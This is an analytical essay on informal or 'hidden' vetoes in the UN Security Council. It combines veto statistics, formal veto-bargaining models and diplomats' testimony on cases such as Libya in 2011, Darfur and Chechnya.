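Failures for lack of nine votes have become more common. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes*, found that only one draft fell short of nine votes between 2000 and 2009, while permanent members vetoed 14. Between 2010 and early 2019, nine fell short and permanent members vetoed 20. A count of vetoes therefore leaves out almost a third of the drafts that failed in the second period. But not all of these nine were quietly stopped by a permanent member. In June 2018, the United States put forward a text on the Palestinian question that no other member voted for.

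The early decades show that a permanent member with a comfortable majority may not need the veto. Until 1965 most members leaned towards the West. The United States cast no vetoes in those years, while the Soviet Union cast more than 100. According to the British government's paper, Western states could influence the Council well at that time without using the veto much. The United States began to use it regularly only in the 1970s, after decolonisation had changed the UN's membership and the Council had grown to fifteen members.

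### Votes that sponsors expect to lose

Some vetoes come from veto-baiting, in which a sponsor forces a vote it expects to lose. Sievers and Daws describe all 20 vetoes on drafts between 2010 and early 2019 as predictable. Russia complained about such votes in a 2022 General Assembly debate, saying that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad.

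The elected members' drafts on the war in Gaza are a recent example. In November 2024 all ten proposed a resolution demanding an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. It won 14 votes, but the United States vetoed it, according to UN Geneva's *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council* (2024). The ten tried again in June 2025 with the same result, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025).

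The elected members had good reason to expect the June veto. The United States wanted any ceasefire tied to the release of the hostages held in Gaza, and it wanted the text to condemn Hamas's October 2023 attack and say that the group must disarm and leave. Africanews' *US vetoes UN Security Council resolution demanding Gaza ceasefire* (2025) notes that the draft met none of these demands. A third draft from the elected members failed in September 2025 by 14 votes to one. Denmark's ambassador then said that "14 members of this Council have sent a clear message" and that they would keep trying, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025).

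If the elected members had stopped putting drafts to a vote after November 2024, the United States would have two fewer vetoes on its record, though its position would have been much the same. The rise in US vetoes therefore reflects the sponsors' persistence as much as American obstruction. But the votes were not only symbolic, because the sponsors knew from experience that the United States might eventually abstain. It had abstained in March 2024, a month after vetoing an earlier draft, and the Council adopted a ceasefire resolution that the elected members had written.

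Some vetoed drafts come from sponsors who tried to avoid a veto. The Gulf states originally wanted the draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz to authorise force to protect shipping. The sponsors removed this and repeatedly weakened the draft in the hope that China and Russia would abstain, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia, China veto UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz strait* (2026). The draft won 11 votes, but China and Russia vetoed it.

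### France and the United Kingdom

France and the United Kingdom last used the veto on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft that condemned the US invasion of Panama. Both governments can therefore present themselves as restrained. France has proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and the United Kingdom supports a similar code of conduct.

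Even before 1989, the United Kingdom and France rarely vetoed a draft alone. The United Kingdom did so five times out of 30, always on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), and France twice out of 18. Of the other 25 British vetoes, 23 were cast alongside the United States. One veto blocks a draft, so when the United States vetoes, the draft fails even if the United Kingdom abstains. The British government's paper reports that between 1997 and 2015 the United Kingdom abstained on eight of the ten Middle East drafts that the United States vetoed, and supported the other two.

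France and the United Kingdom also write many of the Council's texts, so fewer drafts that they dislike come to a vote. The veto count also leaves out their veto threats and other resistance since 1989. France publicly threatened a veto over Iraq in 2003, and Nahory describes British opposition to the 2004 text on children in armed conflict. Nahory also writes that the United Kingdom sometimes joined the United States in blocking import contracts for Iraq in the sanctions committee, where one objection was enough to block a contract.

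On its own, their record since 1989 could mean that they stop drafts privately, accept texts they dislike, or seldom face a draft they would need to veto.

### Other public signs of disagreement

People have interpreted the low veto counts of the 1990s in opposite ways. The British government's paper attributes the absence of vetoes in 1991 and 1992 to better cooperation, which allowed members to resolve contentious issues before they drafted resolutions or voted. Nahory thinks permanent members kept blocking decisions in private. In both accounts, members settled disputes before the vote, and the number of vetoes cannot show whether they did so freely or under threat.

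The Council adopted 77 resolutions in 2016 and 44 in 2025. This decline is consistent with permanent members stopping more drafts early, but there are other explanations. Many resolutions renew missions or sanctions, so the Council needs fewer of them when a mission closes or a sanctions regime ends. To use the decline as evidence of hidden vetoes, one would have to identify resolutions that members wanted and did not get.

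Members are also agreeing less often on the resolutions they do adopt. In 2025, only 27 of 44 (61.4%) were unanimous. This shows open disagreement, but not that hidden vetoes are increasing. A sponsor can get a unanimous vote by weakening a text until everybody accepts it, as in the 2004 case, and may get abstentions if it keeps a disputed provision. Falling unanimity could even mean that sponsors are conceding less. Sievers and Daws think the growing number of divided votes partly reflects members being less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public.

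### The General Assembly's debates on vetoes

In April 2022, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, an initiative led by Liechtenstein that requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it. The members that cast the veto may speak first. They do not have to explain themselves, but Security Council Report found that they had all chosen to speak at these meetings. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.

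The debates produce a public statement of the reasons for a veto, but they do not overturn it. At the October 2026 meeting on the Iran experts, China blamed the dispute on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and on American strikes against Iran during negotiations. The European Union argued that the Council still needed the experts. The Assembly's president was then to send a summary to the Council, according to Global Issues.

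Security Council Report lists 13 sets of General Assembly debates on vetoes up to the end of 2025, two of which followed vetoes on amendments. One of those vetoes, in December 2023, blocked an amendment that Russia had proposed orally to a resolution on Gaza, which the Council adopted at the same meeting. The Assembly had to debate the veto of that amendment, but it does not have to debate a hidden veto that blocks an entire draft.

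This gives permanent members a reason to block drafts privately. Formal vetoes still rose after April 2022, though one might expect them to fall if many members had responded in this way. On SCProcedure's list, permanent members blocked eight proposals in the 44 months before the resolution and 20 in the 44 months after it, up to the end of 2025.

The increase does not rule out a shift, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza produced more disputed drafts and may have increased both kinds of blocking. The resolution may also have encouraged sponsors to force votes, since a veto now gives them a second public debate. But there is little sign that the debates deter permanent members. France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the resolution. Security Council Report suggests that France and the United Kingdom gave up little by doing so because they had not cast a veto since 1989.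 It also suggests that the United States may have worried less because many of its vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already discusses often.

There is therefore no good evidence that the resolution has shifted blocking from public vetoes to private threats. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many drafts sponsors dropped under threat of a veto before and after April 2022, but the UN does not record those numbers.

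## Why a veto threat usually ends without a vote

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modelled how the sponsor of a proposal bargains with someone who can block it, mostly with American politics in mind. Their models help explain why a Council member with great blocking power may seldom use it in public.

### The basic model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local votes on public spending. A school board proposes a budget, which voters can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending returns to a level the law sets in advance. Voters therefore compare the proposal with this fallback, not with the budget they would like best. The worse the fallback is for them, the more the board can get them to approve.

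Later researchers applied the idea to the US president's veto over bills. Cameron and McCarty (2004) review this work in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. They place policies on a line and assume that each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. If Congress knows which bills the president will accept, it passes the one it likes best, or passes nothing if it likes none of them better than the status quo. The president never vetoes anything, yet policy ends up closer to the president's wishes than it would without the veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we cannot infer the extent of veto power from how often presidents veto bills.

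The simplest version of the model fits the Council better than it fits Congress, because Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds majority and the Council has no procedure for overriding a veto.

Suppose a line from 0 to 10 measures how strongly the Council responds to a crisis. The status quo is 0, the penholder wants 10 and a permanent member wants 3. Doing nothing and a text at 6 are both 3 points from that member's ideal, so it will accept anything from 0 to 6, if only by abstaining. The penholder proposes 6 and the Council adopts it. Nobody casts a veto, but the text is 4 points weaker than the penholder wanted.

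If the permanent member wants 0, it prefers the status quo to any text the penholder might offer, so the penholder has no reason to write a draft. The table below shows how the result depends on the permanent member's position.

| Permanent member wants | Strongest text it accepts | Penholder proposes | Shortfall for the penholder | Vetoes |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
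| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No draft | 10 | 0 |

A penholder that knows the permanent member's position can start with a draft at 6. No draft at 10 then exists, and the permanent member does not need to make a threat. A researcher who obtained every version of the text would find no sign that anyone had weakened it.

Six is probably the most the penholder could get, since the permanent member gains nothing from a text at exactly that point. Cameron and McCarty cite experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another can only accept or refuse. People often refuse small shares, even though they then get nothing, and proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. Those experiments did not involve vetoes over policy, but they suggest that a prudent penholder would leave some margin.

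The fallback matters in the Council too. If the crisis would worsen to −4 without a resolution, the member that wants 3 would accept even a text at 10, because 10 is no further from 3 than −4 is. A penholder therefore gains when other members fear what will happen if a mission's mandate expires. The opposite was true of the Mali sanctions. Their expiry suited Russia, so France had little to offer that Russia would like better.

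### Why permanent members still cast vetoes

The basic model cannot explain the vetoes that do occur. One explanation is that the penholder does not know exactly what the permanent member will accept.

Suppose the penholder doesn't know whether the permanent member wants 3, as before, or only 1. A member that wants 1 accepts nothing above 2. The penholder can make only one proposal. A text at 2 is sure to pass and gains the penholder 2 points over the status quo. A text at 6 gains 6 points if the member wants 3 and nothing if it wants 1. If *p* is the probability that the member wants 3, the text at 6 gains 6*p* on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is above one third.

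Cameron and McCarty show that an ambitious sponsor takes the risk if the probability of the harder position is below (*m* − *e*)/(*m* − *q*), where *m* is the softer ideal, *e* the harder ideal and *q* the status quo. Here that is (3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or two thirds, which is the same threshold as a probability above one third for the softer position.

A penholder that puts the chance of the softer position at 60% will thus ask for 6. If its estimate is right, it will face a veto 40% of the time. If it puts the chance at 30%, it will ask for 2 and never face one. So the veto rate rises as the harder position becomes more likely, then falls to zero once the risk is too high for the penholder to take. A permanent member with no recent vetoes may be easy to satisfy, or it may be so predictably hostile that no penholder risks asking for more.

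A veto can also occur when the sponsor knows it is coming. Cameron and McCarty describe a "blame game" in which Congress passes a bill because it expects a veto that will make the president look extreme to voters. This works only if voters are unsure of the president's views and Congress puts less weight on policy, relative to political gain, than the president does. Veto-baiting in the Council is similar, with other governments and the public as the audience.

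If sponsors misjudge the other side, vetoes should surprise observers, but a veto in a blame game can be obvious in advance. Cameron and McCarty cite a study by Gilmour, who found that American newspapers had predicted most presidential vetoes. Sievers and Daws likewise considered all 20 vetoes on Council drafts between 2010 and early 2019 predictable. That favours the blame-game explanation for those vetoes. But a sponsor may have misjudged a permanent member weeks earlier, then held the vote anyway because withdrawing the draft would have been embarrassing.

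Both explanations make the number of vetoes a poor measure of blocking power. The number rises when sponsors wrongly guess that a draft will escape a veto, or when they want a confrontation. How often that happens is a poor guide to how many drafts they weakened or never wrote.

### Acting without the Council

When the Council fails to agree, a powerful state may still be able to change the status quo alone or with allies. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) models bargaining among states with vetoes when a superpower has this option. He finds that the superpower's ability to act outside the Council helps it get agreements that others would otherwise veto, though usually not on exactly the terms it wants.

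In the case where no draft appeared, the superpower wants 10 and another permanent member wants 0. Now suppose the superpower could act alone and achieve 8, but would lose 5 points by doing so. Its total loss would be 7 points, 2 from falling short of 10 and 5 from acting alone. That is less than the 10 it loses if nothing happens, so its threat to act is believable. The other member now expects 8 rather than 0 if it blocks a draft, so it prefers any text weaker than 8. The superpower prefers any text stronger than 3 to acting alone. Both therefore gain from a resolution between 3 and 8, and where it falls in that range depends on which of them has more bargaining power.

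If the superpower lost 9 points by acting alone instead of 5, it would be better off doing nothing, and the other member could safely block a resolution. The force of a hidden veto therefore depends on what its target can do without the Council. A small state that sponsors a draft can usually do much less than the United States.

Council approval must have some value, or a superpower that can act without it would not bother to negotiate. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that working through a body whose members have different interests gives foreign leaders and their publics information about the coercing state's intentions, which affects how much international support that state gets. By Thompson's logic, much of the disadvantage of acting alone is losing that support.

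The theory may also explain why the Council became more active after the Cold War. Earlier research mostly credited lower tension among the permanent members, according to *Bargaining in the Security Council* (Johansson, 2023), a review of a 2022 book by Susan Hannah Allen and Amy Yuen. Allen and Yuen argue that the other permanent members made concessions to the United States to keep some control over what it did. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) describes a similar pattern in September 2013, when the United States, after threatening to strike Syria, agreed with Russia to bring the Council a plan for dismantling Syria's chemical weapons.

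A state that can act alone may also skip the vote, as the United States and its allies did over Iraq in 2003. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Council authorisation because it feared a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto, according to Security Council Report. Allen and Yuen conclude that Russia privately approved of the bombing while condemning it in public. If so, NATO expected a veto from a government that did not really want to stop the bombing. Allen and Yuen's conclusion needs support from other evidence, however, because Johansson found many factual errors in their book, including a wrong account of the double veto.

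### Repeated dealings

A penholder that fails with one text can usually write another. But Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that, if both sides know each other's positions, the sponsor makes the same offer however many rounds there are, because the veto player knows that waiting will bring nothing better.

This changes when the penholder is unsure whether the permanent member wants 3 or 1, as in the earlier example. Suppose the penholder would propose 2 after a refusal, but there is an even chance that talks collapse first. A member that wants 3 would then no longer accept 6 in the first round. If it refuses, it has an even chance of a text 1 point from its ideal and an even chance of the status quo, 3 points away. The average distance is 2 points, so the most it will accept at first is 5. It would refuse a text at 5.5 even though it prefers that text to the status quo.

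Such a refusal is a formal veto in Congress, but a permanent member of the Council can object to the draft during the silence procedure and later claim that it negotiated in good faith. It also has more reason to hold out on important subjects, because the Council is likely to return to them if talks fail.

Extra rounds do not necessarily weaken the penholder. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that when both sides are patient, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In some equilibria the sponsor keeps making concessions and loses most of its advantage. In others it uses a tactic they call leapfrogging, making a weak offer first and a stronger one later.

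For example, suppose the penholder wants 10 and the other member wants either 4 or 7. The penholder opens just below 4. A member that wants 4 accepts, because it gets almost what it wants. A member that wants 7 refuses and waits for a text at 10, which is slightly closer to 7 than the opening draft is. After a refusal, the penholder knows the member wants 7, so it can demand 10 and has no reason to retreat. This may be hard in the Council, where other members would probably treat a tougher second draft as bad faith. But Ali and colleagues also find that a sponsor expected to keep conceding can do worse than one limited to a single offer. This gives penholders a motive, besides convenience, to circulate drafts late and set short deadlines.

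Permanent members also negotiate with each other repeatedly on other subjects. In another model that Cameron and McCarty review, a president vetoes an early bill to seem more extreme and get better terms on later ones. This incentive weakens as the president's term runs out. Permanent members' seats don't expire, so they may always have some reason to protect a reputation for firmness.

### Bluffing

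A permanent member gains if others think its position is tougher than it is. In the example, a member that wants 3 would like the penholder to believe it wants 1, since a text at 2 suits it better than a text at 6. The penholder knows this, so it cannot simply take the member's word.

Threats can still be informative. Cameron and McCarty explain a model by Matthews in which the president makes a statement before Congress writes a bill and faces no penalty for bluffing. In the Council, suppose the penholder would propose 10 if it heard no objection and 6 if it heard a threat. A member that wants 9 has no reason to threaten, because it prefers 10 to 6. The penholder can therefore infer from a threat that the member is not a supporter, but it cannot tell how firmly the member is opposed.

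A member that wants a text at 7 would accept one at 10 rather than have none, but it prefers 6 to 10. It can get the weaker text by threatening a veto that it would never cast. Because the penholder gives way, nobody discovers the bluff. The result is still a hidden veto, and even someone with a full transcript of the negotiations might not be able to tell whether the member meant its threat.

Evidence from the United States suggests that veto threats bring concessions. In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron describes how presidents used threats and vetoes to win concessions from a hostile Congress. Tests on threats from the Truman to the Clinton presidencies also strongly supported Matthews's model. However, presidents often make their threats in public, which makes them much easier to study than threats in the Council.

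### The cost of being seen to veto

Vetoes can damage a government's reputation, and Allen and Yuen add public harms like this to Voeten's model. If the harm from a veto is equivalent to 1 point for the permanent member that wants 3, that member will accept texts up to 7 instead of 6. The penholder then proposes 7, so the harm changes the resolution even though there is again no veto on record.

A permanent member with more to lose from casting a public veto has more reason to object in private, but its threats to veto are also less believable. It is unclear from the theory alone which effect is larger.

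Some vetoes instead benefit the member that casts them, for instance by showing loyalty to an ally. If that benefit is worth 1 point, the same member will accept only texts up to 5, and it will veto a text at 5.5 even though it prefers that text to the status quo.

### How well the model fits the Council

A resolution covers several issues, such as whom to blame, which measures to impose and how long they last. Cameron and McCarty say that most predictions of the simpler models hold with more than one issue, but they leave open what happens when the sides are also signalling their positions. Trades across subjects are a larger problem, and Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left them out. If China did become penholder on Afghanistan partly because it let the Haiti resolution pass, anyone modelling the Haiti talks alone would misjudge what China was willing to accept.

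The model also assumes that the penholder offers one text. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, show that an uncertain sponsor may do better with a menu. In the earlier example, the penholder could offer a choice between 2 and 4. A member that wants 1 would take 2, and a member that wants 3 could take 4, since both are equally close to its ideal. The penholder gains more on average than from a single text at 2, so the chance of the softer position must now be above one half, rather than one third, to justify risking a veto with a text at 6. Alternative wordings in a working draft may serve as such a menu, in which case negotiations before the vote prevent some of the vetoes that the one-offer model predicts.

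The Council has five veto players, so a text has to be acceptable to the most reluctant of them. The penholder is often a permanent member too, and Gifkins (2021) finds in *Beyond the Veto* that permanent members gain influence from drafting as well as from informal vetoes. The penholder's ideal of 10 may therefore differ from what most members want.

Elected members have little power in such models. Winter (1996), in *Voting and vetoing*, found that committee members without a veto get none of the gains from an agreement in equilibrium. When all five permanent members support a text, its sponsor needs only four of the ten elected members and can replace any one that asks for too much. Elected members have more influence in the real Council, where they sometimes write drafts and win changes, but Winter's result helps explain why sponsors usually reach agreement with the permanent members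 first.

Finally, the penholder can misjudge what another member will accept, even when it knows exactly what that member wants, if the two disagree about what will happen without a resolution. If the penholder thinks the crisis will worsen to −2, it will expect a member that wants 3 to accept 8. But if that member thinks things will stay at 0, it will veto anything above 6.

### The case for veto threats

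The numbers in these models measure only what governments want. The penholder's preferred text may not be the best one, and a text at 6 may be wiser than one at 10.

Russia has argued in the General Assembly that the veto should compel members to find compromises. An early threat can also save time, because the sponsor learns before calling a vote that the text will fail. In Matthews's model, this information leaves the sponsor better off, since it could ignore any statement that did not help it. But a threat can also protect a narrow interest, and the sponsor's concession does not show that the objection had merit.

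The veto may also keep powerful states in the system. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE, 2019) summarises a model by Antonin Macé and Rafael Treibich of an organisation that cannot force its members to comply. In the model, some states would ignore any decision against their interests, and giving them a veto can secure their cooperation. In 1945, the governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference similarly argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on serious obligations because of a decision they had not agreed to.

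Security Council Report calls the veto a "safety valve" because it lets permanent members restrain one another before a dispute turns into a conflict between them. If the Council could order force against a nuclear power or its close ally, some members might try to carry out the order. It is hard to know how often the veto has prevented such a conflict, because nuclear deterrence and caution would also explain why none occurred.

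This argument is strongest where a major power's vital interests are at stake. It is a much weaker justification for blocking an investigation or a humanitarian measure that no major power would fight over. A commission that Canada set up in 2000 made a similar distinction, proposing that permanent members agree not to veto military intervention to protect civilians if a majority supported it and their own vital interests were not involved.

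The argument also doesn't justify keeping threats secret, since a public veto would stop the same action. Privacy does let a government change its mind without appearing to give in, which may make compromise easier. It also lets the government avoid explaining its objection to anyone outside the negotiations.

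## What diplomats and observers report from closed consultations

Bargaining theory explains how a veto threat can work without a vote, but it cannot show whether a permanent member made one in a particular negotiation. For that evidence, researchers rely mostly on people who took part in the talks or heard about them from participants. These accounts appear in Council speeches, memoirs, press reports and academic interviews, and readers can check a few of them against UN documents.

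### Nahory's examples

Nahory wrote for an advocacy group and wanted the veto abolished, so the examples in *The Hidden Veto* need checking, and some are better supported than others.

The best-documented account is a complaint that Curtis Ward, a Jamaican ambassador, made at a public meeting on 31 August 2001, where members reviewed the Council's work that month. Nahory quotes Ward as saying that the threat of the veto "determines the way the Council conducts its business". In the United Nations transcript, Ward calls the veto undemocratic and complains that "the mere threat of its use" can keep members from seriously discussing what to do. The UN's press summary, *As Security Council Reviews Its Work for Month of August* (2001), includes the charge that the Council failed to act on a Middle East question that month because of a veto threat.

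Jamaica was in the second year of its term, and Ward spoke on the record in front of the permanent members. The statement is good evidence that an experienced elected member thought veto threats were stopping discussion, but weaker evidence that the Council would otherwise have acted. A veto threat over Israel and the Occupied Territories was easy to believe, since by Nahory's count six of the eight vetoes between 2001 and May 2004 were American vetoes on that subject.

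Nahory's story about Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador on the Council in 1999 and 2000, is harder to confirm. In the second half of his term, van Walsum reportedly brought up Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatists, during a debate on another subject. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, interrupted and made clear that Russia would block further discussion. The Council's president ruled van Walsum out of order, and according to Nahory, Chechnya never came up again.

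Global Policy Forum's *Membership and Presidency* lists both men as Council representatives in 2000, so they could have had this exchange. If the meeting was public, its transcript should include the interruption and the ruling, but Nahory gives no date or meeting number and cites no witness.

Lavrov's threat, as Nahory describes it, would also have had no legal force, because the veto does not apply to agenda decisions. But a United Nations survey of Council practice found no case from 2000 to 2003 in which the Council adopted a procedural proposal despite a permanent member's negative vote. If the story is true, Russia got its way because no other member insisted on a vote.

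In April 2000 the UN Commission on Human Rights, where no state had a veto, adopted a resolution on Russian abuses in Chechnya. Human Rights Watch's *UN Chechnya Vote Welcomed* (2000) praised the vote but complained that the text was too weak and left the investigation to a Russian national commission. The contrast with the Security Council's silence suggests that the veto mattered. But the Commission's resolution suggests that a text about a powerful state may be weak even where that state has no veto.

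Nahory describes in more detail the negotiations over Resolution 1539 (2004), on children in armed conflict. In January 2004, France presented a draft based on a report by the Secretary-General that listed Chechnya and Northern Ireland as armed conflicts. Russia and the United Kingdom objected to this label, especially because the draft would have placed the listed places under monitoring. They signalled a veto by "refusing to support" the text. UN officials then corrected the report to call the two places "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously after four months of negotiation.

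Nahory cites the report and two official corrections by document number, so readers can look up the change in wording. The reason for the change is harder to check, because Nahory names nobody who heard the objections. Refusing to support the draft could also have meant abstaining, which would not have blocked it. If Nahory is right, the two governments changed both the resolution and the report it was based on, which the UN had already published.

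Nahory also writes that Russia "apparently" agreed with the United States in 1999 to drop a veto threat over Iraq in return for no action on Chechnya. The essay gives no source, so the claim is best treated as a rumour.

### Subjects that elected members avoid

Nahory uses the term "double hidden veto" for what happens when repeated threats discourage elected members from raising a subject at all. This resembles the case in the bargaining model where the penholder does not write a text because it knows that none can pass.

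Self-censorship is hard to prove because the proposal is never made. An ambassador may stay silent because a veto seems certain, or because the government at home has little interest in the subject or fears retaliation on another issue. Diplomats from former elected members could give the most useful evidence by listing the proposals they considered and dropped, but Nahory quotes none of them on this point.

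Other testimony suggests that elected members are often discouraged from seeking changes to a draft, though not always by the prospect of a veto. Gifkins reports in *Beyond the Veto* that some describe their role as providing a "rubber stamp" for texts the permanent members have already settled. Members who see their role this way may give up on a change that no permanent member would have vetoed.

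Some elected members do keep pressing for action. According to Security Council Report, Sweden pressed the United Kingdom, the penholder on Yemen and Myanmar, to seek a Council text on Yemen in 2017–2018, and Norway did the same on Myanmar in 2021–2022. Gifkins also describes a group of five elected members that threatened to take over drafting on Yemen from the United Kingdom. These examples do not refute Nahory's claim about subjects such as Chechnya, because pressing a reluctant penholder is easier than raising a permanent member's own war.

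### Interviews about Libya

In *Power in Practice*, Adler-Nissen and Pouliot (2014) studied the negotiations that led to the 2011 military intervention in Libya. They conducted 50 interviews, 36 of them in New York with diplomats from 25 countries, including 13 of the Council's 15 members that year. The rest were mainly with NATO and European Union diplomats and officials. All but one interviewee asked for confidentiality. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot went back to several of them to check details, and compared their accounts with foreign ministries' internal notes and press reports.

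In February 2011 British diplomats drafted what became Resolution 1970 in close consultation with France. They showed it to the United States, Germany and Portugal, then to China and Russia, and finally to the other members. The draft authorised "all necessary measures" to get humanitarian aid into Libya, a phrase that normally permits force. The United Kingdom later traded away this clause in negotiations with Russia.

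A strong provision disappeared from the draft after Russia saw the text. Comparing the successive drafts suggests a hidden veto, but the interviews make this less clear, because a penholder may include a clause partly to trade it away. The removal of such a clause is weak evidence of how much the veto weakened the resolution.

China and Russia also had doubts about referring Libya to the International Criminal Court, and argued that the Council should first hear from regional organisations. Because they gave a reason for their reluctance, the sponsors knew what they needed to supply. British and French diplomats then asked Ibrahim Dabbashi, a Libyan diplomat who had broken with Muammar Gaddafi's government, to request the referral in writing. According to a P3 diplomat, South Africa and Russia dropped their objections after that, and China asked for time before agreeing. The Council adopted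 the resolution unanimously on 26 February.

In March the United Kingdom drafted a second resolution, which would create a no-fly zone. The United States wanted a broader authorisation of force. It was serious, though some diplomats at first suspected that it was pushing the text so far in order to provoke another member's veto and avoid getting involved. German diplomats apparently thought that the United States would not go to war, so they felt safe opposing intervention. Germany, a Council member and close American ally, misread a permanent member's position until about two days before the vote.

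The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March with ten votes. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Interviewees gave several reasons why China and Russia did not veto it. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, and Lebanon had suggested wording that ruled out a foreign occupation, which helped overcome Russian opposition. The sponsors also moved quickly, leaving opponents little time to organise. One diplomat thought the media campaign had made a veto too damaging for China and Russia.

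These explanations are plausible, but Adler-Nissen and Pouliot withhold most speakers' nationalities to protect them, so readers often cannot tell whether an account of Russia's reasoning came from a Russian diplomat or from an opponent. They avoid explaining the outcome by governments' motives, which they consider often impossible to establish.

The vote was close. A P3 diplomat recalled that South Africa was still waiting for instructions at the last minute and that Nigeria had decided to vote the same way as South Africa. If both had abstained, the draft would have had eight votes and failed without a veto.

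The clearest description of an expected veto in the interviews concerns the P3. After the bombing began, Russia and other critics wanted an immediate end to the fighting. One diplomat pointed out that three permanent members were taking part in the operation and asked, "Do you think they would allow for a change" through a Council vote? None of the three needed to threaten a veto. But the Russian proposal also failed to win enough support from other members, so it might have failed even if nobody had a veto.

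Adler-Nissen and Pouliot conclude that France and the United Kingdom gained much of their influence on Libya by getting others to accept them as competent diplomats. Ralph and Gifkins, in *The purpose of United Nations Security Council practice*, object that one cannot judge competence without considering what the Council ought to be doing, which in this case was protecting civilians. The dispute matters for hidden vetoes because it affects how one explains an abstention. Russia may have abstained because it was outmanoeuvred, or because it found the case for protecting Libyan civilians hard to oppose.

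### Darfur and the removal of provisions

Gifkins's *Beyond the Veto* draws on earlier research, UN documents and a leaked American cable, but no new interviews. It concludes that permanent members rarely use threats to block a whole resolution and more often use them to get provisions removed. This may be right, but the known cases probably overstate the difference, because researchers can ask about the text of an adopted resolution but have no text to ask about when a draft was never circulated.

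Gifkins describes both kinds of influence over Darfur, the region of western Sudan where a war began in 2003. In late 2003 and early 2004, the United Kingdom and the United States resisted putting Darfur on the Council's agenda to avoid endangering peace talks between Sudan's government and the country's south. Their resistance could have delayed action on Darfur even if they sincerely believed the talks would save more lives.

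When the Council was considering referring Darfur to the International Criminal Court, the United States threatened a veto and obtained an exemption from prosecution for people from countries, other than Sudan, that had not joined the court's treaty. The exemption is in the published resolution, so only the threat depends on testimony. The evidence is therefore stronger than in a case where the same witness is the source for both the threat and the missing provision.

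Sponsors also make concessions to members that have no veto. When the Council authorised a peacekeeping force for Darfur in 2007, Qatar and Indonesia, both elected members, said publicly that they had had reservations about earlier drafts, which the drafters had changed to win their votes. Sudan had rejected a previous peacekeeping resolution, and the sponsors thought it would find a unanimous one harder to refuse. A researcher working only from the earlier drafts might have wrongly attributed these changes to China or Russia.

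### How members signal opposition

Permanent members have one standard way of signalling a veto in advance, the informal polls the Council holds when choosing a Secretary-General. Their ballots have a different colour, so everyone can see whether a candidate would probably face a veto. There is no equivalent for resolutions, so diplomats have to interpret what permanent members say and do.

Journalists and UN staff have recorded some of these signals. In early 2018 Business Recorder published an Agence France-Presse report based on conversations with unnamed Council diplomats. A member of the UN's expert panel on Libya described a failed British draft in New Lines Magazine's *At the UN, a Power Game Over Resolutions*. The table lists their examples with others from the academic studies.

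| Subject | Reported signal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya and the International Criminal Court, 2011 | China asked for more time | China voted for the resolution | Adler-Nissen and Pouliot |
| Myanmar, 2017 | China balked at a resolution | The Council issued a presidential statement | Business Recorder |
| Khalifa Haftar's attack in Libya, 2019 | The United States asked for more time; Russia refused outright | The draft never went into blue | New Lines Magazine |
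| Women, peace and security, 2019 | The United States threatened a veto | The Council adopted the text without provisions on sexual and reproductive health | *Beyond the Veto* |

A request for more time came before a yes vote in 2011, but in 2019 an American request for more time contributed to a draft's failure. Other diplomats grew suspicious of the 2019 request, although the United States had not opposed the idea behind the draft. Russia refused more plainly, but the account in New Lines only presumes that it objected because the text named Haftar, a Libyan commander it supported.

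The retreat from a resolution to a presidential statement in the Myanmar case may have been partly planned. According to the Agence France-Presse report, diplomats proposed a resolution first and then fell back on a statement so that China would appear to have won a concession. Presidential statements require consensus, so China could have blocked the statement too. If the sponsors had expected to end up with a statement all along, they lost less to China's opposition than the abandoned draft suggests. But diplomats who have had to retreat have a reason to say afterwards that they had planned it.

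Members may not know how a permanent member will vote until the last moment. In February 2018, Kuwait and Sweden led talks on a ceasefire resolution for Syria while Russia kept delaying. The ambassadors of all ten elected members appeared before the press together to show their concern. Two days later, Russia's position was still uncertain when the American and French ambassadors walked into the chamber together, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. A diplomat said afterwards that they had been "within inches of failure". If the sponsors had withdrawn the draft that morning, they would probably have blamed a Russian veto threat, and nobody could have shown that Russia would have voted yes.

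### The reliability of witnesses

Diplomats have reasons to slant their accounts. An elected member can blame a veto threat for a failure that was partly its own, and a penholder can present an unwanted compromise as good tactics. In the Libya interviews, P3 diplomats had reason to describe their own skill, and critics of the war had reason to say they had been rushed or misled. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot acknowledge that interviewees may flatter themselves or rationalise what they did.

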